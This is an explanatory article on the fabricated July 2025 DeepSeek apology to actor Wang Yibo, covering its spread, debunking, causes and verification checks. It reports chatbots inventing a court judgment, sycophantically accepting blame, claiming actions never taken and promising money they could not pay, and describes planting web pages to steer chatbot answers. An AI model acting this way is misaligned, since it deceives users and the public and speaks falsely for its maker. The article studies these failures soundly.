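# The fabricated DeepSeek apology to Wang Yibo, July 2025

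## What happened in July 2025?

In the first days of July 2025, screenshots of an apparent apology from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to the actor Wang Yibo spread through Chinese social media, and news outlets reported it as a real corporate statement. DeepSeek had issued no such statement. A chatbot had written the text, which cited a court judgment that people who checked could not find. The apology was for a rumour, with no known basis, that linked Wang to a corruption case.

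Wang, born in 1997, is a Chinese actor, singer and dancer who also races motorcycles and cars. He debuted in 2014 with the boy band Uniq, and his best-known work includes the television series *The Untamed* (2019).

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company founded by Liang Wenfeng in July 2023 and owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. It builds language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of their input, and runs a chatbot that uses them. On 20 January 2025 it released a model named R1, and within a week its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Jiang, Cao and colleagues wrote in *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China's narrative* that the firm had become "impossible to ignore". The company and the chatbot share a name, so a headline about what DeepSeek "said" can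 refer to either.

By the spring such headlines were common. TechNode's *DeepSeek's popularity fuels concerns over misinformation* (2025) reported that the chatbot's output frequently trended on Chinese social media, including its views on which jobs AI cannot replace and its picks for the country's most livable cities. Some of the output was false, even about DeepSeek itself. Caixin's *DeepSeek Becomes Subject and Source of Market Misinformation* (2025) described how the chatbot took in invented stories from the web about companies doing business with DeepSeek and repeated them. By February a dozen listed companies had publicly said they were not working with DeepSeek.

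The chatbot had apologised before. On 22 June, less than two weeks before the height of the Wang episode, a user complained online that it had made up a research result, a research team and progress towards a product. According to Jingshi Live Streaming's *Netizens claim DeepSeek promised compensation of 3000 yuan due to incorrect information* (2025), the chatbot apologised and offered compensation when the user reported the error. The user said the money never came.

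### The verdict of 30 June and the rumour

The corruption case was real. On 30 June 2025 the Beijing No 1 Intermediate People's Court announced that it had convicted Li Aiqing, former chairman and Party chief of the state-owned Beijing Capital Group, of bribery and abuse of power. *Former Beijing SOE chair sentenced to death with reprieve for bribery* (Wei, 2025) reported the verdict in China Daily the same day. For bribery the court sentenced Li to death with a two-year reprieve, a penalty that normally becomes life imprisonment if the prisoner commits no further intentional crime in those two years. It also stripped him of political rights for life and confiscated his personal property. For abuse of power it sentenced him to four years in prison, and it merged the two penalties into the suspended death sentence. Wei does not mention Wang or name anyone other than Li.

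It is much less clear how the unfounded rumour about Wang became linked to this case. Most of the dates for the following days come from *AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination*, a page in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The page lists about forty Chinese reports and commentaries that touch on the episode, with the date, outlet and a short machine-written assessment of each.

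Those assessments should be read with some caution. Four of the entries are copies of one commentary by the news service Jimu News, which argued that the apology was fake but the flood of AI lies was real. The monitor classed two of the copies as an "AI incident", its category for harm that has already occurred, and the other two as "complementary information". Because it classified identical titles so differently, a detail that appears in only one assessment is weak evidence. The titles are better evidence, at least of what Chinese readers saw and when.

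One title of 4 July describes the rumour as still "fermenting", which suggests it was circulating before that day, and blames feuds between fan groups and weaknesses in AI systems. No entry gives a date for when the rumour began. The entries also disagree about the chatbot's role. According to the assessment of a report by the technology outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's model produced false statements that tied Wang to the case. Other entries describe someone feeding the chatbot false material and the chatbot writing what the material suggested.

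The apology, which the company did not write, referred to a real error only if the chatbot had already been telling users that Wang was involved. None of the OECD entries quotes an earlier answer in which the chatbot made this false link, so the error may have been invented too.

### The apology text

The text read like a legal notice. It had DeepSeek accept responsibility for associating Wang with the Li Aiqing case, apologise to him, and cite a court judgment. The OECD assessments describe fabricated legal references and fake legal documents. One names a "content audit failure" as the problem, but it is unclear whether that phrase came from the apology text or from someone's later diagnosis. The assessments mention no compensation or other remedy, whereas the chatbot had offered 3,000 yuan in June.

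According to most accounts, DeepSeek's own chatbot wrote the apology, and according to several, Wang's fans had prompted it (the next section covers how a prompt can lead a chatbot to write such a text). The fans would have welcomed a confession by the company that the story about Wang was false, because it would have answered a baseless rumour.

The date the text first appeared is uncertain, but it was circulating by 4 July. A headline on the news site Phoenix that day said many people had been fooled "today", so the confusion probably peaked within hours of the fabrication being exposed. Another headline from the same day calls the story a fake case that a chatbot's invention had pushed onto the trending lists.

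That news outlets believed the fabricated apology is among the best-attested facts of the episode. Phoenix carried a second piece saying that AI had casually made something up and a wave of media had believed it. A piece on the portal NetEase said the gossip about DeepSeek, Wang and Li had fooled many outlets, and one on the news app Zaker said that many had been deceived. A post on the portal Sina went further and claimed that state media had collectively got it wrong.

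But the OECD entries do not name any of these outlets or record any corrections or deletions. The reference to "state media" rests on one sensational headline. Several newsrooms probably ran the apology as fact, but it is unclear from these accounts how many did, how prominent they were, or whether they later admitted the error.

### The debunking of 4 July

More than thirty of the entries are dated 4 July. Fewer newsrooms than that looked into the matter, since the Jimu commentary accounts for four of those entries and other pieces appear twice. The outlets include Guancha, the technology site MyDrivers, the 21st Century Business Herald and National Business Daily. Every outlet concluded that the apology was fake.

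The debunkers argued mainly that DeepSeek had never officially released the statement and that the judgment cited in it was bogus. One title refers to checks from several sides that found no real basis for the statement. According to several of the OECD assessments, the judgment does not exist. A failed search can't quite prove that, because the public database of Chinese judgments is incomplete. But the two findings support each other, since a company that apologises publicly over a matter of law would presumably publish the apology somewhere and cite a judgment that readers could look up.

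Many of the pieces attributed the invention to "hallucination", the usual term for false content that a language model presents as fact. Others blamed fans, or people who had deliberately fed the chatbot bad information. These explanations are compatible, because a user can ask for an apology and the model can then invent the judgment that makes it sound official.

The affair was confusing to follow, and the 21st Century Business Herald headed its piece "reversal after reversal". First a damaging and baseless story about Wang spread. Then DeepSeek appeared to retract it and apologise for helping to spread it, and then the apology turned out to be fake. The rumour had no known basis before or after the apology was exposed, though a hurried reader could take the exposure as reviving it. A piece that Sina Finance carried on 5 July described Wang as a bystander who should never have been harmed.

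### Did DeepSeek deny it?

Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek disowned the apology. According to the OECD assessment of one Sina Finance report, the company denied issuing any apology. The assessment of another report on the list, with almost the same title, mentions no denial, only that people had mistaken a chatbot's output for a company statement. A third headline, on Sina, announces an "official" refutation and says that fans had induced the AI to produce the false text, but it doesn't identify the official party. In a Chinese headline, "official" could mean the company, a government body or a platform.

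A denial from DeepSeek itself is missing, although the company had responded to false information before. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Tackles Evolving Info Security Concerns* describes a notice about official information and service channels that DeepSeek posted on the messaging service WeChat in February 2025, in response to fake accounts and false information. In March, after a rumour that its next model, R2, would be released on 17 March, an official company account told user groups that the release was "fake news". Pandaily's *DeepSeek Officially Denies the Claim that 'R2 Will Be Released'* (2025) quoted the reply.

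If DeepSeek had done the same in July, at least one of some forty titles and assessments would probably have quoted it, because a quotation from the company would have strengthened any debunking, but none does. More likely, reporters found no apology on the company's channels, and "DeepSeek did not issue this" became "DeepSeek denied issuing this" as the story was repeated. This is not certain, since DeepSeek may have replied briefly to a single reporter. The main finding holds either way, because it depends only on the statement's absence from the company's channels.

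### The commentary that followed

Many writers quickly moved on from the apology. On 4 July itself, National Business Daily used it to introduce an investigation of what it called an AI pollution industry. In this industry, content farms mass-produce junk pages, and 13,800 yuan can buy a favourable mention in a chatbot's recommendations. It is doubtful that anything of that sort was behind the Wang rumour, since the OECD assessment of the article describes a trade in promotional content, and an unfounded story about an actor has no obvious buyer. The article also described a loop in which AI produces false news, the media spread it, and AI systems then learn from the coverage and repeat it.

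Attention then shifted to the press. On 7 July 36Kr published a reconstruction of the events, which it called a farce, and a commentary on Sina mocked journalists who work hard at using AI and are fooled by it. Some coverage referred to legal action over the false claims, but the OECD assessments give no plaintiff, defendant or court for any suit over the apology text. MyDrivers and Phoenix were still carrying the story on 13 July, by then as a joke, under a headline whose writer claimed to be amused on learning the truth.

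## How did a chatbot come to write an apology in its maker's name?

Nobody at DeepSeek had to decide anything for the apology text to exist. Somebody only had to type a prompt into a chatbot. The engine of a chatbot is a language model, which writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token it could add. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it and runs the model again. If the prompt is x and the answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

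P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the preceding words and on patterns the model learned in training. Nothing in the formula represents whether a sentence is true, or whether the company has agreed to a statement written in its name.

The answer is still often true, because true statements are common in the training text. TechNode slightly overstates the point when it writes that AI systems "don't store facts", since a model that reliably names the capital of France has stored something. Problems arise when a model has learned the form of an answer but not its content. For example, a Chinese case number follows a fixed pattern of year, court code, type of proceeding and serial number. A model trained on thousands of them can produce a correctly formatted number for a case that never took place.

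This is hallucination, which *DeepSeek与AI幻觉* (张, 2025), a Tsinghua University report, defines as essentially a "reasonable guess" driven by statistical probability. In the report's first example, DeepSeek was asked for cases of its own use in finance and described an unnamed leading bank that had cut its bad-loan rate by 4.2 percentage points. Models invent academic references in the same way. For *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, a study from the University of Hong Kong's business school, 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues asked models to add three references to a paragraph on consumer privacy. One model supplied authors, years and titles for three papers, and a manual check found that all three were fake.

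### An invented exchange

In an invented example, a company called Heron runs a chatbot of the same name, and a user writes to it: "You have been telling people that the actor Q took bribes. The court cleared him. Issue a formal apology." The chatbot might answer: "Heron sincerely apologises to Mr Q. Owing to a failure in our content review, our system wrongly connected him with a bribery case. Criminal Judgment No. 417 of 2025 confirms that he had no part in it. We have removed the false content."

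The chatbot can't see its conversations with other users, so it bases the admission of guilt entirely on the accusation. The user mentioned a court, and a formal apology that relies on a court normally cites a judgment, so the model supplies a judgment number. Companies give causes like a failure in content review and write their apologies as "we", and the model does the same. The last sentence reports an action that nobody took. The program doesn't consult Heron's managers or lawyers, and the answer appears only on the user's screen. If the user takes a screenshot of the answer without the request, the screenshot looks like a press release.

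The chatbot could more carefully have answered that it cannot check what it told other people and cannot speak for the company. Models often fail to give that answer partly because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, accept blame or supply what the user seems to want. After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further by rewarding some answers and penalising others, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. TechNode suggested that this kind of training led DeepSeek's R1 model to invent content that confirmed what its users already believed.

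蒋 and colleagues tested something close to this by putting false premises into their questions. In one, a supposed owner of an iPhone in 2000, seven years before the first one went on sale, was unhappy with it and wanted a recommendation. A model agreed that the phone had been poor and recommended an "iPhone 2" from 2001 and an "iPhone Nano" from 2005. An accusation that the chatbot has slandered an actor works as a premise in the same way, but is harder to correct because the chatbot has no record to check it against.

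### Earlier apologies and promises

The conversation seems to have gone similarly in the June 2025 case, in which a user said DeepSeek's chatbot had offered 3,000 yuan for an error. According to Jingshi Live Streaming, the user had first tried and failed to confirm the chatbot's research result with the institute the chatbot named. When the user reported the error, the chatbot replied that "the erroneous information will be immediately stopped" and proposed the payment, though a reply in one conversation could neither stop the information nor pay anyone. The user, who said the false data had nearly caused a financial loss, suspected that the offer was more incorrect information, and was very likely right. The story rests on the user's own account.

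Another company's chatbot later went further by promising a user money. Sixth Tone's *AI Hallucinates Flight Refund, Sparking Memes in China* describes how a user cancelled a flight in May 2026 after Doubao, the AI assistant of TikTok's owner ByteDance, said the cancellation fee was 5%, when it was actually 40%. When confronted, Doubao promised 600 yuan and produced a "compensation agreement", then explained that as an AI it could not transfer money. A year earlier, an AI assistant had offered a security guard 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry and proposed a date and place for the signing.

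These cases matter for the Wang episode because none of them seems to have needed a forger. An ordinary complaint was enough to draw out an apology, and in Doubao's case a document with a legal title. (Whether such a promise binds the company is a separate, legal question.)

### How often did DeepSeek's models make things up?

DeepSeek's models hallucinated fairly often in 2025, though the figures depend heavily on the test. TechNode gave hallucination rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, on a benchmark from the American company Vectara. The benchmark measures how often a model's summary of a short document contains something the document does not support. An apology that cites a nonexistent judgment is a different kind of failure, because the model was not working from a source document.

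The Hong Kong study tested both faithfulness and factual accuracy in Chinese, according to the school's own release, 港大經管學院's *AI大語言模型幻覺控制能力深度評測報告* (2025). It scored 37 models on how well they controlled hallucination, so higher scores are better. For faithfulness, which means following instructions and keeping to a supplied text, V3 scored 80 and R1 scored 68. Vectara also found R1 worse. For factual accuracy, which included invented references and false premises, V3 scored 49 and R1 scored 52. The two were about equally weak on facts, where the best model scored only 73, so R1's reputation as much the worse fabricator seems to come from summarising tests.

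蒋 and colleagues concluded that current models tend to follow instructions strictly but invent facts easily. If a user asks such a model for a formal apology, it will write one in the proper form and make up any missing details.

Those figures are now old, and there is less recent evidence on DeepSeek. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots fail the pro-China misinformation test* reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Testers asked DeepSeek whether China had blockaded four major Taiwanese ports during a military exercise in December 2025. It answered yes, which NewsGuard identified as false. One answer can't show how often DeepSeek makes this kind of error, but it shows that a later version of the chatbot accepted a false claim in a question.

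### Hallucination, fans or planted pages?

Chinese coverage offered several explanations for the apology text. The conversation that produced it would probably show which is right, but none of the titles or assessments in the OECD monitor mentions a published chat log or quotes the prompt. The Doubao user, by contrast, posted their conversation, so other people could see how the promise came about.

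On 7 July, 36Kr published a reconstruction titled "DeepSeek向明星道歉,起底闹剧背后的真相", which promises the truth behind the farce. According to the OECD assessment, the article blamed both a model that falsely tied Wang to the corruption case, with no known basis, and fans who used the model to create fake apologies. But the assessment also says the public mistook the statements about the corruption case for official ones, when it was the apology that people took for official. The assessment is machine-written and seems to have confused the unfounded rumour with the apology, so it is a poor guide to the order of events.

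The evidence for hallucination is strongest for the judgment. Nobody who looked for it could find it, and models are known to invent such citations, though a human forger could have invented one too. Hallucination explains the apology as a whole less well, because a chatbot writes only when someone prompts it. The prompt might have been innocent, since a user could have asked how DeepSeek had responded to the baseless story about Wang, and the model could have made up a response.

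The claim that fans asked for the apology appears in several reports. It is plausible, since fans had a motive and chatbots tend to apologize when accused. But the assessments identify no fan or account, and the headline that most directly blames fans attributes the finding to an unnamed "official" source. It is also unclear what the fans intended. A fan who sincerely believed that the chatbot had slandered Wang might demand an apology and mistake the answer for a company statement. Someone else might use a nearly identical prompt to get a convincing statement to pass off as real.

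Data pollution explains how a chatbot could have come to repeat the unfounded rumour in the first place. The court announced the verdict against Li Aiqing on 30 June, too late for the training data of a model in use that week. A chatbot's information about the verdict had to come from the user or from web retrieval, in which the chatbot searches for pages and bases its answer on them. If those pages carried the rumour, the answer could repeat it. One OECD assessment mentions people "feeding AI with fake evidence", which could mean posting pages for chatbots to find or pasting false material into a conversation. Pasted material would affect only that conversation. The assessments identify no planted page and no chatbot answer that cited one.

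These explanations can all be partly true. Rumour posts may have led the chatbot to make a false statement about Wang, an angry fan may have demanded an apology for it, and the model may then have invented the judgment. But the chatbot need not have made a false statement first, since a fan who had seen the baseless rumour on social media could have put it into the prompt. Most likely, a user, quite possibly a fan, asked for an apology or something close to it, and the model made up the legal detail. Deliberate pollution is possible but has the least evidence to support it.

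The OECD monitor's classifications don't help establish who wrote the prompt, because they concern whether harm occurred. The monitor also applied them inconsistently. Besides classing reports of the event as "AI incident" and "complementary information", it classed one report of 4 July as an "AI hazard", meaning that harm could plausibly follow, because the article reported no actual harm.

### Planted pages and paid answers

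Data pollution existed before July 2025, though its part in the Wang episode is doubtful. The closest precedent is the false stories in February about companies doing business with DeepSeek. In *莫让AI成为操纵市场的工具!*, a commentary for the state newspaper Economic Daily, 李 (2025) reported that investors had traced some of these stories to groups of accounts that posted the claims in bulk on investment platforms and stock forums so that chatbots would use them as sources. The people behind the posts then got a chatbot to repeat the claim, circulated a screenshot of the answer, and sold their shares when the price moved.

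Both this scheme and the Wang apology used screenshots of chatbot answers. A claim looks more credible in a chatbot's answer than in a post from an anonymous forum account, because the chatbot seems neutral. The commentary does not name the investors or show their evidence, so it is less certain that the scheme was organised than that chatbots gave false answers. When Caixin put such questions to DeepSeek's chatbot on 21 February, the chatbot fairly consistently advised checking official announcements or news reports, or asking the company concerned. But 李 asked an unnamed model a similar question at about the same time and got a wrong answer.

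By the summer, there was an industry devoted to getting clients into chatbots' answers, known as generative engine optimisation (GEO). KrASIA's *How much does it cost to get your product mentioned* explains that a model answers first from its training data, which stops at a cutoff date, and may search the web when a question concerns something recent. GEO tries to influence what that search finds. An agency writes articles about the client and publishes them across portals and local media, typically 40 to 50 pieces before results appear. Agencies also study which sites each chatbot tends to cite. DeepSeek often cites official websites, while Doubao relies on content from ByteDance's video app Douyin.

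In its investigation of 4 July, National Business Daily gave a price of 13,800 yuan for a chatbot's recommendation, which is in line with other reports. KrASIA's *GEO or gimmick?* put the going rate for a mention in DeepSeek's answers at several thousand to more than 10,000 yuan. Later that month, Zheng (2025) reported in *DeepSeek Boom Spurs Marketing Shift From Search Engines to AI-Optimized Content* that many companies were moving their marketing from search engines to chatbots.

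The result can be hard to spot. In *《环球时报》记者调查采访GEO服务公司*, a Global Times inquiry by 陈, 杨 and 王, the law professor Yao Jia described AI summaries that might list five cleansing oils, four from famous brands and one from an unknown brand, with no notice that it is an advertisement.

State television gave the clearest demonstration in its consumer-rights programme of 15 March 2026. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) recounts how an industry insider bought a GEO program online and fed it details of a nonexistent smart bracelet, the Apollo-9. The program wrote more than a dozen articles, with fake customer reviews, and published two of them. Two hours later, an AI model quoted their claims in answer to a question about the bracelet. The insider published 11 more articles over the next three days, including sham expert reviews and industry rankings. After that, when he asked for a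 health bracelet recommendation without naming the Apollo-9, two models included it.

Two articles were enough to produce the first result, probably because nobody else had written about the Apollo-9. Qing Xiao, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, said in The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) that chatbots are easiest to manipulate on niche topics, where they have little data. Although Wang himself is hardly a niche topic, a search for him together with Li Aiqing in the first days of July 2025 would have found little except the baseless rumour, so a few posts could have swayed an answer without anyone paying for them.

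### From chatbot to news report and back

Chatbots could also have repeated the apology as fact. Once a news site reports that DeepSeek has apologised to Wang, a reader may ask a chatbot whether that is true. The chatbot searches the web, finds the report and confirms the apology, citing it. Another writer can then quote the confirmation. Each round seems to add a source, although everything goes back to one screenshot. With web retrieval this can happen within hours, as the Apollo-9 showed. It can also happen more slowly, when developers train a new model on web pages that include earlier chatbot output.

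It is uncertain whether chatbots went on to confirm the fake apology in July 2025. One OECD assessment says "further AI interactions" reinforced it, but does not identify the chatbot, the question or the answer. None of the other assessments reports a test in which a chatbot confirmed the apology. Such a test would have been easy on 4 July but is impossible now, because the web has since filled with debunkings.

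A later experiment makes the loop plausible. *AI也会「以讹传讹」？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a study by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Oxford and three other universities. They set up small networks of AI agents, programs that can act on a language model's output. One agent promoted false claims to five ordinary ones. The agents could exchange messages, keep private memories, and search and publish on a simulated web. An ordinary agent that accepted a claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find.

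When asked directly, the ten models in the study accepted at most 9.1% of the 540 false statements. After ten rounds in a network, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could talk to each other. One of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-32B, went from accepting none to accepting an average of 94.5%. In a further test with two smaller models, the researchers silenced the false agent after five rounds but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, average acceptance had changed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

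The study included no DeepSeek model, and its loop is more direct than the real one, since a newsroom that believes a story can still check it before publishing. The results on correction are probably more useful for the Wang case. In a network of Qwen3-8B agents, the acceptance rate without countermeasures was 84.4%. A general reminder to think independently lowered it only to 79.7%. Articles that rebutted the specific claim lowered it to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every ordinary agent lowered it to 27.8%.

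The debunkings of 4 July rebutted the specific claim, and a chatbot that searched the web after that day would have found them next to the reports they corrected. The Apollo-9 case suggests that such corrections can take time to work. The Star reported that some users were still getting recommendations for the bracelet a day after the broadcast. By 19 March, four days after the broadcast, most chatbots had updated their answers to say that the bracelet was not real.

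## Why did news outlets report the apology, and which checks would have exposed it?

A newsroom could have learned within minutes that DeepSeek had not published the apology. It is much easier to see why the text looked real than to establish why editors didn't look further. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD monitor, the media amplified the false story "without verification", but the titles and assessments on the monitor's list include no quote from an editor explaining what the newsroom did or skipped.

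### Why the text looked real

The apology was worded like a legal notice and cited a court judgment. Its format was also familiar, since Chinese companies and entertainers' agencies often post formal statements as images. The citation probably did the most to make the apology believable, because a case number looks easy to check and readers may assume that whoever printed it had checked it.

On 4 July Sina carried a guide to recognising AI-made legal documents, with three tips in its headline: look at the details, check with the authority and use common sense. Looking at the details helps least, because an invented case number can follow the official pattern.

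The apology also seemed to come from the wrongdoer. People tend to believe an admission that harms whoever makes it, and American courts admit some statements "against interest" that they would otherwise exclude as hearsay. But this reasoning only works if the supposed wrongdoer made the statement, and the person who typed the prompt was not harmed by admitting DeepSeek's guilt.

By July, Chinese readers were also used to treating the chatbot's output as news. Lists of its opinions had trended, and TechNode reported that Shenzhen's Futian District had introduced 70 "AI digital employees" built with DeepSeek. An apology from DeepSeek seems less strange when a local government has given the model a job title. The June story about 3,000 yuan had already made the company and its chatbot harder to distinguish, since Jingshi Live Streaming wrote in its headline only that, according to internet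 users, DeepSeek had promised the money.

Finally, outlets could cite one another. Chinese portals often reprint articles, as they did with the Jimu News commentary. If the apology spread the same way, an editor who saw it on four sites might have mistaken one screenshot for four separate sources.

The apology's wording, its supposed author and its acceptance by several outlets are documented. These features probably persuaded editors, though this is an inference.

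The evidence for causes inside newsrooms is weaker. Haste is a plausible cause, because the text was circulating within four days of the verdict against Li Aiqing and was exposed quickly. But a newsroom that took its time would have made the same mistake if it trusted another outlet.

Outlets may also have reported the apology to make money from clicks, a motive authorities have documented in other AI rumours. In one case described in Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* (2025), a media company in Changsha used AI tools to invent a fine of more than 1.4 million yuan for a 65-year-old fruit vendor, hoping to attract clicks. Police detained two of its employees for three days. The outlets in July, however, seem to have believed their story, and wanting traffic would not have prevented them from checking the statement first.

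The third proposed cause is that journalists were using AI themselves. The Sina commentary of 7 July mocked them for it, and a chatbot could have misled an editor who asked it to summarise or confirm the news. But nothing on the OECD list identifies a newsroom where this happened.

### Checking the statement at its source

Reporters could first have checked DeepSeek's own accounts, which the company had publicly identified. According to ChainCatcher's *DeepSeek Reminder* (2025), the company warned on 31 January 2025 that it had only one account on X and that a supposed personal account of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was an impersonation. On 6 February it published a fuller notice on WeChat. Asia Business Daily reported that DeepSeek listed official accounts only on WeChat, the social network Xiaohongshu and X, and said that information on unofficial or personal accounts "does not represent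 DeepSeek's views".

A reporter in July could therefore have checked DeepSeek's three official accounts and its website. DeepSeek's notice listed no account on the microblogging site Weibo, so a screenshot of a "DeepSeek statement" from a Weibo account should have raised suspicion at once. A chatbot's answer didn't count as an official announcement either, because the notice told the public to rely on what the official accounts posted.

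Finding no apology on DeepSeek's official channels would show that the company had not published one there. It would not quite prove that none existed, because a company can delete a post or send a letter to the injured person's lawyer. A reporter can also check the wrong account, since ChainCatcher found several on X that used DeepSeek's avatar and similar names. Following links from the company's website is safer than searching for its name. In April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) was still reminding people to rely only on its official accounts, so the confusion had evidently persisted.

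Reporters could also have traced the screenshot by searching for an unusual sentence from its text, sorting the results by time and looking for the oldest copy. If an ordinary user had posted it, reporters could have asked that person to reopen the conversation and scroll up to the prompt. A prompt asking for an apology would have proved that the chatbot wrote it at the user's request.

Tracing an image to its first poster works badly when that person has deleted the post or shared the image in a private group. The oldest copy a search finds is only the oldest surviving public one, and its poster may have received the image from someone else. In the Wang case, the OECD titles and assessments don't identify the first poster, so it is unclear whether a journalist could have traced the image on 4 July. A journalist who couldn't trace it still had a reason to wait, because an outlet that doesn't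 know where a statement came from has no basis for attributing it to the company.

In the spring of 2025, DeepSeek added a line of grey text at the bottom of its chatbot's page saying that the content was AI-generated and that users should examine it carefully. A screenshot of the whole page would probably have included this line, which would have shown that the text came from a chat window and not from a company announcement. A missing line would have shown very little, since anyone can crop an image or paste the text into a new one.

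### Looking for the judgment

Searching for the cited judgment is a weaker check than it seems, because China Judgments Online, the official public database, leaves out whole categories of decisions. Under rules the Supreme People's Court issued in 2016, courts don't publish judgments that involve state secrets or crimes by minors, and they may withhold others they consider unsuitable. They have also published far fewer judgments since about 2021.

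Timing was a bigger problem in this case. Under the 2016 rules, courts must publish a judgment within seven working days after it takes legal effect. A defendant in a criminal case has ten days to appeal, and a high court must approve a suspended death sentence before it becomes final. The court announced the verdict against Li on 30 June, so a reporter who searched for the real judgment on 4 July would probably have found nothing. A failed search therefore could not show whether a citation to such a recent judgment was false.

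The search could still have been decisive if the cited number belonged to another case, such as a theft or a traffic accident. Even without the database, a reporter could have compared the number with what the court had announced. The Beijing No 1 Intermediate People's Court has its own code, so a number with another court's code could not refer to its judgment against Li. The year in the number is less useful because it is when the court registered the case, which may be before the year of the judgment.

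The criminal judgment against Li was unlikely to have supported the apology, because a criminal court decides on the charges against the defendant and does not normally certify that someone who was never charged is innocent. A ruling on the unfounded rumour about Wang would more naturally come from a defamation suit. The defendant in an ordinary civil case has fifteen days to answer the claim, so no court could have heard and decided such a suit between 30 June and 4 July.

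That argument has a gap, because nobody has established when the baseless rumour began. If it was already circulating months before the verdict, a defamation judgment was possible, so the dates made the citation doubtful but did not disprove it. Dates were more useful in an earlier case from Sixth Tone's report, a rumour that cited the national census to claim that 5.2% of Chinese people born in the 1980s had died by 2024. A Shanghai fact-checking platform discredited it by pointing out that the census data dated from 2020 and could not supply a figure for 2024.

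### Asking the people who would know

News outlets could have asked DeepSeek whether it had issued the apology. An explicit denial would have settled the question, but the company was quite likely to stay silent, which would have left it open. DeepSeek is private and has no stock-market investors to inform, so it can let a rumour pass, unlike the listed companies that denied business deals with it in February.

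News outlets could also have asked the court, a better source for the judgment because its own register includes cases that never reach the public database. In the similar case of the fruit vendor's invented fine, local internet authorities and police found no record of the case. Their answer was stronger evidence than an empty web search because they had access to the records. However, a court's press office may take a day to reply, or not reply at all, so this check suits a newsroom willing to wait.

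Asking a chatbot is quick but unreliable, because a chatbot has no access to the company's decisions and may confirm the apology based on the same reports the editor is trying to check.

The point can be put in terms of probability. Suppose the web already contains reports of the apology, and the chatbot answers "yes" whenever it finds one. It is then just as likely to say yes if the apology is fake as if it is real:

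P(yes | real) / P(yes | fake) = 1

The chatbot's answer is equally likely whether the apology is real or fake, so by Bayes' rule it should not change the reader's estimate of the odds that the apology is real. A chatbot would be more useful if it found DeepSeek's official accounts and reported that the apology was missing from them, but only because the reader could then check those accounts directly.

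Chatbots also make mistakes about news that nobody has tampered with. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, part of an international study by public broadcasters, journalists at the German broadcaster DW found notable flaws in 53% of AI answers and factual accuracy problems in 29%. One answer named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office, and a chatbot that makes this kind of error can easily miss a debunking published the same morning.

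Chatbots are no better at debunking some false claims already in circulation. NewsGuard put ten such claims to seven Chinese chatbots, which failed to debunk them 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek. Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had promoted all ten, so the figure may not apply to celebrity news.

Such errors matter because readers adopt the chatbot's conclusions. 闫 and 谭 (2026), of Beijing Normal University, measured this effect in *当 AI 事实检查出错时* ("When AI Fact-Checks Go Wrong"). In April 2025, they showed 450 Chinese internet users two true and two false Weibo posts on health topics, such as whether Bluetooth earphones cause cancer. Participants judged each post before and after reading a fact-check from DeepSeek. For one true post and one false one, the researchers had told DeepSeek to rewrite its check so that it reached the wrong conclusion.

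Before reading DeepSeek's checks, participants were about as accurate as if they had guessed. Correct checks raised their accuracy from 49.8% to 82.3%, while wrong checks lowered it from 51.8% to 20.8%. When DeepSeek called a post true, participants' willingness to share it rose from 4.57 to 5.57 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the post was true. The participants could not consult other sources, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary life. But an editor on deadline who consults only a chatbot is in much the same position.

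### Would an AI label have helped?

China mainly addresses this kind of confusion by requiring labels on AI-generated material. Rules from 2022 already covered some of this material. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and three other government bodies issued broader labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September, about two months after the false apology.

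For text, the measures require a visible notice in the content or on the page where the user interacts with the chatbot. They also require a hidden mark in the file's metadata, which stores information about where the file came from. Sixth Tone noted that users, as well as service providers, must label content. VOI's *All DeepSeek-Generated Content Is Now Labeled AI-Generated* reported that DeepSeek told its users all its output would carry both kinds of mark.

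This probably wouldn't have stopped the apology text. A screenshot is a new image, so it doesn't inherit a hidden mark from the chatbot's text. Copying the words into a post loses the mark too. The visible notice survives only if the user includes it, and someone who wants the text to pass as a company statement has a reason to cut it off.

Even a notice that survives may not be enough, because it shows only that a machine wrote the words, and the question in July was whether DeepSeek had approved them. An AI company might well use its own model to draft a real apology. To draw the right conclusion, an editor had to understand that anyone can get the chatbot to write in the company's name. People also stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

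闫 and 谭 tested whether a better label would help. They divided participants into four groups. The label was either highlighted at the end of DeepSeek's fact-check or shown in grey text at the bottom of the page. It gave either the usual general warning or a longer one advising users to cross-check the information and beware of algorithmic bias and hallucination.

After reading the checks, people who saw the more visible label judged 50.3% of the posts correctly, compared with 52.8% for those who saw the grey text, a small but statistically significant difference. The more specific wording made no significant difference to accuracy. Apparently, 70 of the 450 participants could not say where the label had been.

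Labels mainly had an effect when DeepSeek had called a post false. If it had wrongly rejected a true post, the highlighted label lowered people's rating of that post's accuracy by a further 0.58 points on a ten-point scale. The specific wording helped when DeepSeek had correctly rejected a false post, lowering the rating by 0.39 points. But when DeepSeek had wrongly endorsed a false post, as in a case like Wang's, neither change to the label made people significantly more sceptical. 闫 and 谭 suggest that a prominent warning may make the system look professional and so strengthen trust in its verdict, though they did not test this explanation.

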